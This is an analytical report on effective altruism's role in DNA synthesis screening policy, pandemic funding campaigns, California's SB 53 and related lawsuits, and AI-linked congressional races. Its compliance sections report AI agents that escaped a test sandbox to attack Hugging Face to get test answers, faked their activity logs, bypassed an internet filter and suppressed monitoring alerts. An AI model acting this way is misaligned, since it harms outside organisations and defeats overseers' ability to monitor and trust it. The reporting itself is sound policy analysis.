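| Step | Legal force | Known advocates |
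|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance, 2010 | None | A federal advisory board |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Bound federal agencies | RAND staff, for section 4 as a whole; Johns Hopkins had proposed the mechanism in 2019 |
| White House framework, April 2024 | Condition of federal grants, resting on sellers' own word | Johns Hopkins and NTI, among others |
| Trump's research order, May 2025 | Bound agencies to replace the framework | Mainly critics of gain-of-function research |
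| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | No single group stands out |
| White House policy, November 2026 | Condition of federal grants, with official tests and penalties | ARI and other biosecurity and AI safety groups |

Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding, and a later president can rewrite it.

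### The advocates and their ties

Most of the non-profits that campaigned for screening have taken money from the movement's donors. Fewer have a closer tie.

| Group | Part in screening policy | Tie to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Proposals in 2019, legislative testimony, help with compliance | Funding from Open Philanthropy. The centre opened in 1998 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | Advocacy; launched IBBIS | Funding, for its biosecurity programme |
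| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | Free, open-source screening software | Its director, Piers Millett, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| SecureBio | Research on screening and on AI's biological risks | Funding from Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Progress | Co-organised an open letter in 2026 | Funding from Open Philanthropy |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Recommendations that partly inspired a Senate bill | Congress created it. A Horizon fellow supported its chair, Senator Todd Young |
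| DNA sellers, such as Twist Bioscience | Endorsed the same bill | None known |

Effective altruism's influence is hardest to judge at the Johns Hopkins centre. The centre advocated screening while Open Philanthropy was funding it, but it had worked on biological attacks for nearly two decades before the first grant. The grants probably let it do more of the work it was already doing.

Their money may have mattered more for technical work, which few people do. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) announced that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, had hired Tessa Alexanian, who had helped to build the IBBIS software. They also wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on one necessary part of their strategy. With so few people in the field, a grant for two or three engineers can change what tools a small seller has.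 The money is much less likely to have changed the administration's mind about screening.

### Bills that would bind every seller

A lab that takes no federal money can still buy synthetic DNA from any seller, and a seller that serves only such labs has little reason to pay for screening. Congress would have to pass a law to close that gap.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in January. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the commerce secretary to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test new safeguards. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*,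 adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests.

The bill came only partly from the movement. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces it in part to the biotechnology commission. A press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office lists endorsements from that commission, a research consortium and four companies: Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo Bioworks and Aclid. NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) and ARI also endorsed it. Sellers that already screen have a commercial motive, since requiring every seller to screen would remove the price advantage of rivals that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes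 rules to suit itself.

In June 2026 the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation organised an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included life scientists, former White House officials and people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. They argued that AI could supply the knowledge most would-be attackers have lacked to get biological weapons, but admitted that the present evidence was "genuinely mixed". For example, a SecureBio and RAND analysis listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* found that language models often gave novices in a laboratory study incorrect advice. The signatories also noted that governments had recognised the need for screening decades earlier, so their case did not depend on whether AI helps attackers.

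A House bill followed at the end of August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill had passed by mid-November. Both expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and enact the combined bill early in the new term. NTI proposes giving the Commerce Department a year to write rules covering every provider, reseller and machine maker.

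### What tests of sellers have found

Published tests support the demand for official checks. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped to found SecureBio, and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 sellers had filled test orders that good screening should have stopped. Esvelt also helped to create a free screening system that competes with existing ones, so he had a reason to look for weaknesses in them. But the failure rate was 95%, so even a large bias in the test would not mean that sellers' screening was reliable.

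The second well-known result comes from a study in *Science* in October 2025, which found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies behind the software released fixes before the paper appeared. The fixes only help sellers that install them.

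Members of the industry consortium promise to screen and are often said to hold about 80% of the market, but a buyer with bad intentions would look for a supplier in the other 20%. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. NIST's tests could show how far the industry is from the second goal. By December 2026, screening was legally required for some buyers in the United States but had not yet been implemented, because the policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

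### Britain's strategy and the European proposal

Britain had a biological security strategy in 2018, a year before the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) began work. CLTR is a London think tank that EA donors help fund. Its head of biosecurity policy, Cassidy Nelson, came from the Future of Humanity Institute. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by CLTR's co-founders and Toby Ord, asked the government, among other things, to ensure that companies screen all synthetic DNA.

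The government replaced its biosecurity strategy in June 2023, and CLTR says it helped shape the new one. Public documents support part of this claim. Ministers held a call for evidence in early 2022, which gave outside groups a formal way to contribute, and the government later acted on screening. But the pandemic had given every department a reason to rethink its plans, and Johns Hopkins and NTI were making similar recommendations on DNA synthesis. CLTR's claim to have contributed is credible, though drafts or officials' testimony would be needed to show that the strategy would have been much weaker without CLTR.

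The strategy covers how the state understands, prevents, detects and responds to biological threats, from natural outbreaks to attacks. The government put its total spending in this area across departments at about £1.5 billion a year. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group, called the strategy an important step for health security but said it would need "sustained attention on implementation", according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*.

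Britain chose to issue guidance on gene synthesis screening, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates to 8 October 2024. The guidance describes good practice for both sellers and buyers but carries no penalties. *Future Proof* had asked for full coverage, so its request was only partly met.

The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would require sellers of risky biotechnology products, including certain synthetic DNA, to check what customers order and whether they have a legitimate need for it. If the European Parliament and the Council approve it, these duties would bind sellers across the EU whoever the customer is, which neither the American policy nor the British guidance does. American purchasing rules may affect foreign sellers before then. Hopkins argues that companies abroad will screen orders to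 keep access to the US market, which could spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

### The campaign for $30 billion

Gronvall told *Science* in November 2026 that screening was only one of many tools, and that governments should spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for the next pandemic. Effective altruists had campaigned unsuccessfully for such spending five years earlier.

Biden's American Jobs Plan of March 2021 proposed $30 billion over four years for vaccines, treatments, manufacturing and biosecurity. The idea also had support outside the effective altruism movement. That January, a bipartisan commission on biodefence had called for $10 billion a year for a decade. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group, then tried to keep the full $30 billion in the Democrats' spending bill. Sam Bankman-Fried funded the group, and his brother Gabe, a former congressional aide,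 ran it.

The economic case was strong on paper. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $320 billion a year, or $3.2 trillion over a decade. Spending $30 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the ten-year loss by 1%. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody could show how much the money would reduce the loss, but the spending could still be worthwhile even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

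Congressional negotiators were not persuaded, and by July 2021 they were reportedly discussing about $5 billion. Guarding Against Pandemics and public health groups protested, and in September the White House published its own multi-year $65 billion plan. Matheny and Cameron were both in the White House at the time, so the campaign had sympathetic experts in government as well as private funding.

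| Date | Proposal | Amount for pandemic preparedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | American Jobs Plan | $30 billion over four years | Became part of talks on a larger bill |
| September 2021 | White House plan | $65 billion | Congress did not fund it |
| November 2021 | Build Back Better bill, as the House passed it | Roughly $3 billion, plus $7 billion for public health | Died in the Senate |
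| March 2022 | Biden's budget request | $88 billion over five years | Congress did not fund it |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | None | Became law |
| December 2022 | Annual spending law | Ordinary yearly budgets, with modest increases | Became law |

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia ended the Build Back Better bill in December 2021, citing inflation and the national debt, and no pandemic lobbyist could have prevented that. The earlier cuts are a better measure of the campaign's influence. Democrats controlled both chambers, but they had already cut the $30 billion by about two-thirds, even counting the general public health money, while finding far larger sums for childcare and clean energy. Those programmes had organised beneficiaries, which pandemic prevention lacked, as the Oxford brief of 2014 had predicted.

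Republicans were even less willing to fund pandemic preparedness. In the spring of 2022, Congress could not agree on funding for vaccines and treatments during the ongoing COVID-19 pandemic, which made a large fund for the next pandemic very unlikely.

Congress finally appropriated a small amount. In the spending law for 2023, the three main federal programmes for developing, buying and storing medical countermeasures got about $2.7 billion between them, some $365 million more than the year before. The law also created a White House office to coordinate pandemic preparedness, which Paul Friedrichs later led. The office was a real gain, but a small part of what the campaign had wanted. In August 2025 the Trump administration started to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, more than the 2023 increase.

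The campaign failed despite ample funding. The Washington Post later counted at least $70 million that the Bankman-Fried brothers had spent since October 2021 on research, campaign donations and other projects in the name of pandemic prevention. After the Senate talks broke down, part of that money went to the 2022 elections, including Carrick Flynn's congressional candidacy. When FTX collapsed that November, Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned and the group lost its main funder, weeks before Congress passed the spending law. The $30 billion proposal had been defeated 11 months earlier, so the fraud did not cause that defeat, but it left nobody with comparable resources to try again.

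### Why AI gained more binding law

Between 2023 and 2026, governments imposed more binding rules on private companies for AI than for biosecurity. The AI rules came from three American states and the European Union. No American law yet requires every DNA seller to screen orders, and Europe's proposal is still a draft.

Biosecurity started with more law than AI did. A 2002 statute already controlled who could possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, while frontier AI developers had no rules specific to them. The United States also adopted two strict biosecurity funding policies in 2026. One covered DNA, and the other, issued in July, stopped federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Violators of the July policy could lose funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International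 Projects* (2026).

These policies are stricter for the people they cover than SB 53 is for AI companies. NIST will test sellers and their software, whereas California's legislature dropped the outside audits from SB 53. A research university that depends on federal grants could lose far more in funding for violating these policies than the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

Most of the difference comes from who pays for the work. The federal government funds a large share of American biology, so presidents of both parties could attach conditions to grants without asking Congress. Private investors fund frontier AI, so anyone who wanted to bind its developers had to persuade a legislature. Advocates found willing legislatures in California, New York and the European Union, where ChatGPT had made the subject popular. Biosecurity groups needed a statute less at first, because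 an executive policy could reach many of the buyers they cared about.

Industry opposition explains little about which bills pass. California passed SB 53 over the objections of trade associations, while a bill in Congress to regulate DNA sellers has been in committee since January 2026, even though leading sellers asked for regulation. Few voters have heard of gene synthesis, so senators face little pressure to advance the bill.

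## Compliance: whether the new rules changed what AI companies do

The largest AI developers have published most of the safety documents the new rules require. A few have also changed how they train and test models, mainly after their own agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Nobody has shown that the risk of a catastrophe fell. Published documents show that companies met their duties on paper. Only a change in behaviour would show that those duties mattered, and such a change may not make anyone safer.

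### Scores for the promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House about testing, security and openness, and nine more companies joined them over the next year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the promises, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to attack its models to find faults. A company got a point for each step that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had taken.

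The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Meta was one of the 11, though it did fairly well overall. It was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so a promise to guard them was a poor fit with its practice.

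A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, and describing defences in detail also helps thieves. A point is weak evidence too, because it shows what a company said about itself. The scoring excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its own result. OpenAI, the top scorer, later lost control of its agents during tests. The study is good evidence of compliance on paper, but it can't show whether the promises changed anything, partly because there is no score from before July 2023 to compare with.

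The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of practices in its AI Safety Index. No company scored above a C+ in the December 2025 edition. One of the index's data sheets, *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), covers lobbying, which the White House study did not cover. It records that Meta, which had promised to be careful, opposed New York's RAISE Act through several industry groups and wanted federal law to override state rules. The index is independent of the companies, but it is not neutral, because the institute campaigned for binding rules in Europe and has a stake in the question.

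### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Most of them already had one. The first such policies appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, with no penalty for failing to do so, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in the month before the law took effect, so about three in five had kept the promise.

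Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five were on METR's list. (Brookings also puts the law's compute threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which can't be right, since outside estimates put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at a fifth of the threshold.) These companies already wrote frameworks before the law, though it could still change what they wrote.

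Anthropic offers the best comparison because it was the first major company to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the plan explains how the company evaluates cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model, and how it would respond to an incident. In 2025, Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy set formal danger thresholds only for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research, and left cyberattacks for further study.

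Anthropic's new document follows the dangers listed in SB 53 more closely than the earlier text did, but it is less clear whether the company's conduct changed. Anthropic was already testing its models' hacking ability, so the document may only describe what its staff were already doing.

Anthropic kept its older policy alongside the new one. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reports that OpenAI did the same in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its existing Preparedness Framework. Each company can rewrite its voluntary policy at will but must justify changes to the one required by law.

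In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, but it did not prevent the change because it never requires a pause.

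Many people regard Anthropic as the large developer closest to effective altruism, which made it more likely than most to keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage, even without a law requiring it. Its reasoning was also hard to dismiss, because a developer that stops alone gives up its place to rivals who may be less careful. That is an argument for rules that bind every developer at once, which no American state has adopted.

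### The first alleged breach

In the same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on any model with high hacking ability, to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

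OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high hacking ability and can work alone for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had explained its intent in the safety report published with the model.

Attorney General Rob Bonta could have asked a court to fine OpenAI up to $1 million. But he would have had to prove that OpenAI broke a rule it had written itself, despite the company's own account of what the rule meant. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a precise one, unless the state objects to the vagueness itself.

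Bonta was building up his office's capacity at the time, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In October, the California Attorney General's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) listed the office's work on AI, including an inquiry into sexual images made with Grok, legal advice to businesses, and two new laws on chatbots and toys that Bonta was ready to enforce. The release did not mention SB 53 and gave no sign of an active case under that law, though the omission proves little.

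The incident reports are even harder to check, because developers send them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and the law exempts them from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who helps oversee the law as chair of the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at a hearing in August 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Basic choices about the law were still open in its eleventh month. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) try to help California decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Several of the writers have since changed jobs. One works at the emergency office that receives the reports, two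 are at Coefficient Giving, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Governor Newsom's expert group, has joined Anthropic. People with funding ties to the movement thus have some part in carrying out the law as well as proposing it, though so do people employed by the companies it covers.

### What government tests have changed

The best-documented result of the British and American institutes' tests is that companies fixed weaknesses in their products. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The same month, Anthropic said test attacks by the two institutes had led it to rebuild part of its safeguards.

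The evidence for these claims comes mainly from the companies themselves. The claims are plausible, because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. But each company chose which findings to describe, and both benefit from looking cooperative. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason not to embarrass the companies that grant it. Neither company said that a test had delayed a release.

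The longest known interruption by the US government, the three-week restriction on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, relied on export law, not on any power of the testing centre. The evidence therefore suggests that testing changed companies' conduct modestly. The institutes made some products harder to misuse, but the companies still decided whether and when to sell them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

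The rules faced a more severe challenge in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

The best account of California's response is Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), from the news site Mission Local. The timeline below also draws on the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and the California Attorney General's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

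| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents | OpenAI |
| May | OpenAI agents hijack a German website | The public learns of it from Reuters in September |
| June to July | Agents use a software flaw to reach the internet from a test | OpenAI missed or ignored the signs, according to the state |
| July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face for two and a half days | Hugging Face, which informs OpenAI days later |
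| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | The public |
| 10 August | State officials tell legislators that SB 53 required no report | The public |
| Late August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | The public |

The victim told the developer about the attack. Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

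Snow's answer follows from a concession in 2025, when Wiener limited the reporting duty for some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. When Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the duty to report hacking now applied only if someone was physically hurt. Nobody was injured when Hugging Face lost control of five customer datasets.

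A report was arguably due anyway under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The emergency office evidently read the clause more narrowly, or thought the deception had not raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report.

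Other duties had more effect, although most of them had little to do with frontier AI:

| Rule | Did it apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reports | No, according to the state | No report required |
| SB 53, duty to follow a published framework | Yes | No announced penalty |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California over its restructuring | Yes | Bonta said his office was involved from the start |
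| EU AI Act | Disputed, because of its exemption for research | Formal requests for information |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not in force until January 2027 | None |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Yes, according to the state | Lawsuit in November |

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who had to approve OpenAI's change of corporate structure. In a 2025 agreement, he obtained a binding promise that an internal committee would review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He got this commitment through his power over charities' assets. It was stronger than anything SB 53 imposes, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face hack.

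Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored both of Wiener's bills, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such losses of control. Both men have an interest in saying so, and a yearly audit could easily have missed a flaw that the agents found between June and July. The case for mandatory audits is stronger when it comes to investigating the incident afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, which wrote the main independent report, could examine only what OpenAI allowed. They covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed odd behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the failure. An auditor with a legal mandate would not have needed to accept those terms.

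The movement helped by supporting outside experts. METR began inside Paul Christiano's research centre, and Redwood has received money from Open Philanthropy. Without that funding, OpenAI would have had fewer qualified outsiders to invite. But no law the movement had won gave those outsiders a right to enter the company.

### Why the companies paused training

On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run and suspended most other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the second pause to agents that had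 probed US government websites over the summer.

None of the laws in force required either pause. That leaves company policy and outside pressure, which are difficult to separate.

The timing suggests that outside pressure made OpenAI stop, at least in August. The company had seen warning signs in May and, in Calvin's words, "continued business as usual". It stopped only after the attack became public. By then the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had written to OpenAI on behalf of a group of states, complaining that it had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated. The group included 15 states, among them Texas, Alabama and Utah, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. But OpenAI may also have stopped because an attack on another company is far more serious than odd behaviour inside a test, and any sensible policy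 would treat the two differently. In September the immediate cause seems to have been technical, but by then Bonta had opened an investigation and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

Anthropic also held back, saying at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its own models broke into three organisations. Six months earlier, it had given up its pledge to pause. That pledge was much broader than the suspension, so the comparison isn't exact, but in 2026 both companies held back more because of a public failure than because of their written commitments.

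The attack also changed what OpenAI asked of legislators. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recalls that the company had opposed SB 1047 and had not favored SB 53 either. In August it called for amendments to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its main request, that developers should have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. This would close the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported only if developers also had to report what they found to the state.

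### California sues under older laws

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. His complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, neither of which was written with AI in mind. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its experiments. The second covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

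According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and that it had made only 27 public. If that is right, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's disclosures knew of about a third of the cases, and scores like those of Wang and colleagues would not reflect the rest.

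NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling the inquiry and discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. He has a point about the other labs, since four campaign groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days earlier. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists a false tip to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian health database among the incidents. They could not have sued under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. The problem still matters even if the whole industry shares it, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's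 precautions were adequate.

The fines would probably be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Bonta could argue for a higher count, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation, and he also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices. The larger threat to the company is a court order to change how it tests models. SB 1047 would have let the state seek such an order under rules written for that purpose, while under the older laws a judge has to work out what a safe AI experiment looks like.

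### Whether the risk fell

OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards since July. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) lists tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more money for catching misbehaviour early. OpenAI also told CBS News that it had notified the affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). If these accounts are accurate, the company has changed its conduct, but nobody outside it has verified most of the changes.

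According to an Associated Press report on Bonta's complaint, OpenAI found in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The October finding could mean that the new safeguards were failing, or that OpenAI had started looking harder and was finding faults that were already there.

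The number of incidents is a flawed measure of risk for the same reason. A company that searches its logs more carefully will report more losses of control, even if its agents are behaving better. To estimate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many tests each company ran, how capable the models were and what counted as an incident. The companies don't publish this in comparable form. Even a falling rate would be weak evidence about the risk of attacks that could kill large numbers of people, since none of the known incidents came close to that.

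From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without naming the companies. Unless the law's definition of an incident changes, the summary will not include attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

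## Elections and the reaction of opponents

Effective altruist donors and their allies have put money into three closely watched races for Congress. Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon in 2022, Alex Bores lost in New York in June 2026, and Scott Wiener won in San Francisco that November. Only Flynn had worked for the movement's organisations. By the time Wiener won, senior Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name, and a student newspaper had accused its members of planning the public alarm about AI.

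### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

In May 2022, Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district around Salem. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, was openly associated with effective altruism, and campaigned largely on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent about $11 million on the race. House Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats and rarely takes sides in their primaries, spent about $1 million more supporting Flynn, and several of his rivals condemned it.

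Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37% of the vote to Flynn's 18%. Flynn got roughly 13,000 votes, so Bankman-Fried's committee spent more than $800 per vote. The advertising probably helped an unknown candidate finish second in a crowded field, but it also let his rivals ask why a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas cared who represented Salem. Voters heard little about AI, so the result doesn't show how they feel about regulating it.

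### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. He has no known job at an EA organisation, but people with ties to the movement donated to his campaign. He therefore counts as an effective altruist only if the definition is based on funding or on support for the same policies.

He was the first major target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, defended him. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the first sums, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* recorded later sums from federal filings. The final figures below come from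 Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| Final | $8 million | $19 million |

The last figure depends on which committees it includes. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* credits Public First with $15 million of support for Bores, and smaller committees account for at least part of the rest.

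The committees supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, though Politico's reporters wrote after the midterms that Big Tech's money had "buried" him (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The totals are closer if they include the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave to support Micah Lasher, the eventual winner, which brings the money against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million.

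Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had come within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

Neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Public First wanted to claim that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, according to Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he would not take direction from them.

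### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Like Bores, he has no known job at an EA organisation, and his ties to EA are through donations and shared policy. Public First passed $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

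Wiener's opponent in November was another Democrat, Connie Chan, a city supervisor backed by Pelosi and several large unions. Chan conceded the next day, saying that she expected the margin to narrow significantly but saw no path to victory. Because both candidates were Democrats, the party's large wins across the country that week can't explain Wiener's victory.

AI is not an obvious explanation for Scott Wiener's win either. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* describes him as a politician with more than 100 laws to his name, best known for his work on housing and LGBTQ+ rights. The state and local Democratic parties endorsed him, and some wealthy technology leaders backed him. His AI bills did not stop him from winning, but this does not show that they helped.

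### The 2026 totals

Leading the Future supports a single, light federal law that would override the states' AI laws. Public First, co-founded by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supports stricter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, so whether to call it an EA group depends mostly on whether Anthropic counts as part of the movement.

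Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the network's non-profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not allow its gifts to the non-profit to be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, since Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

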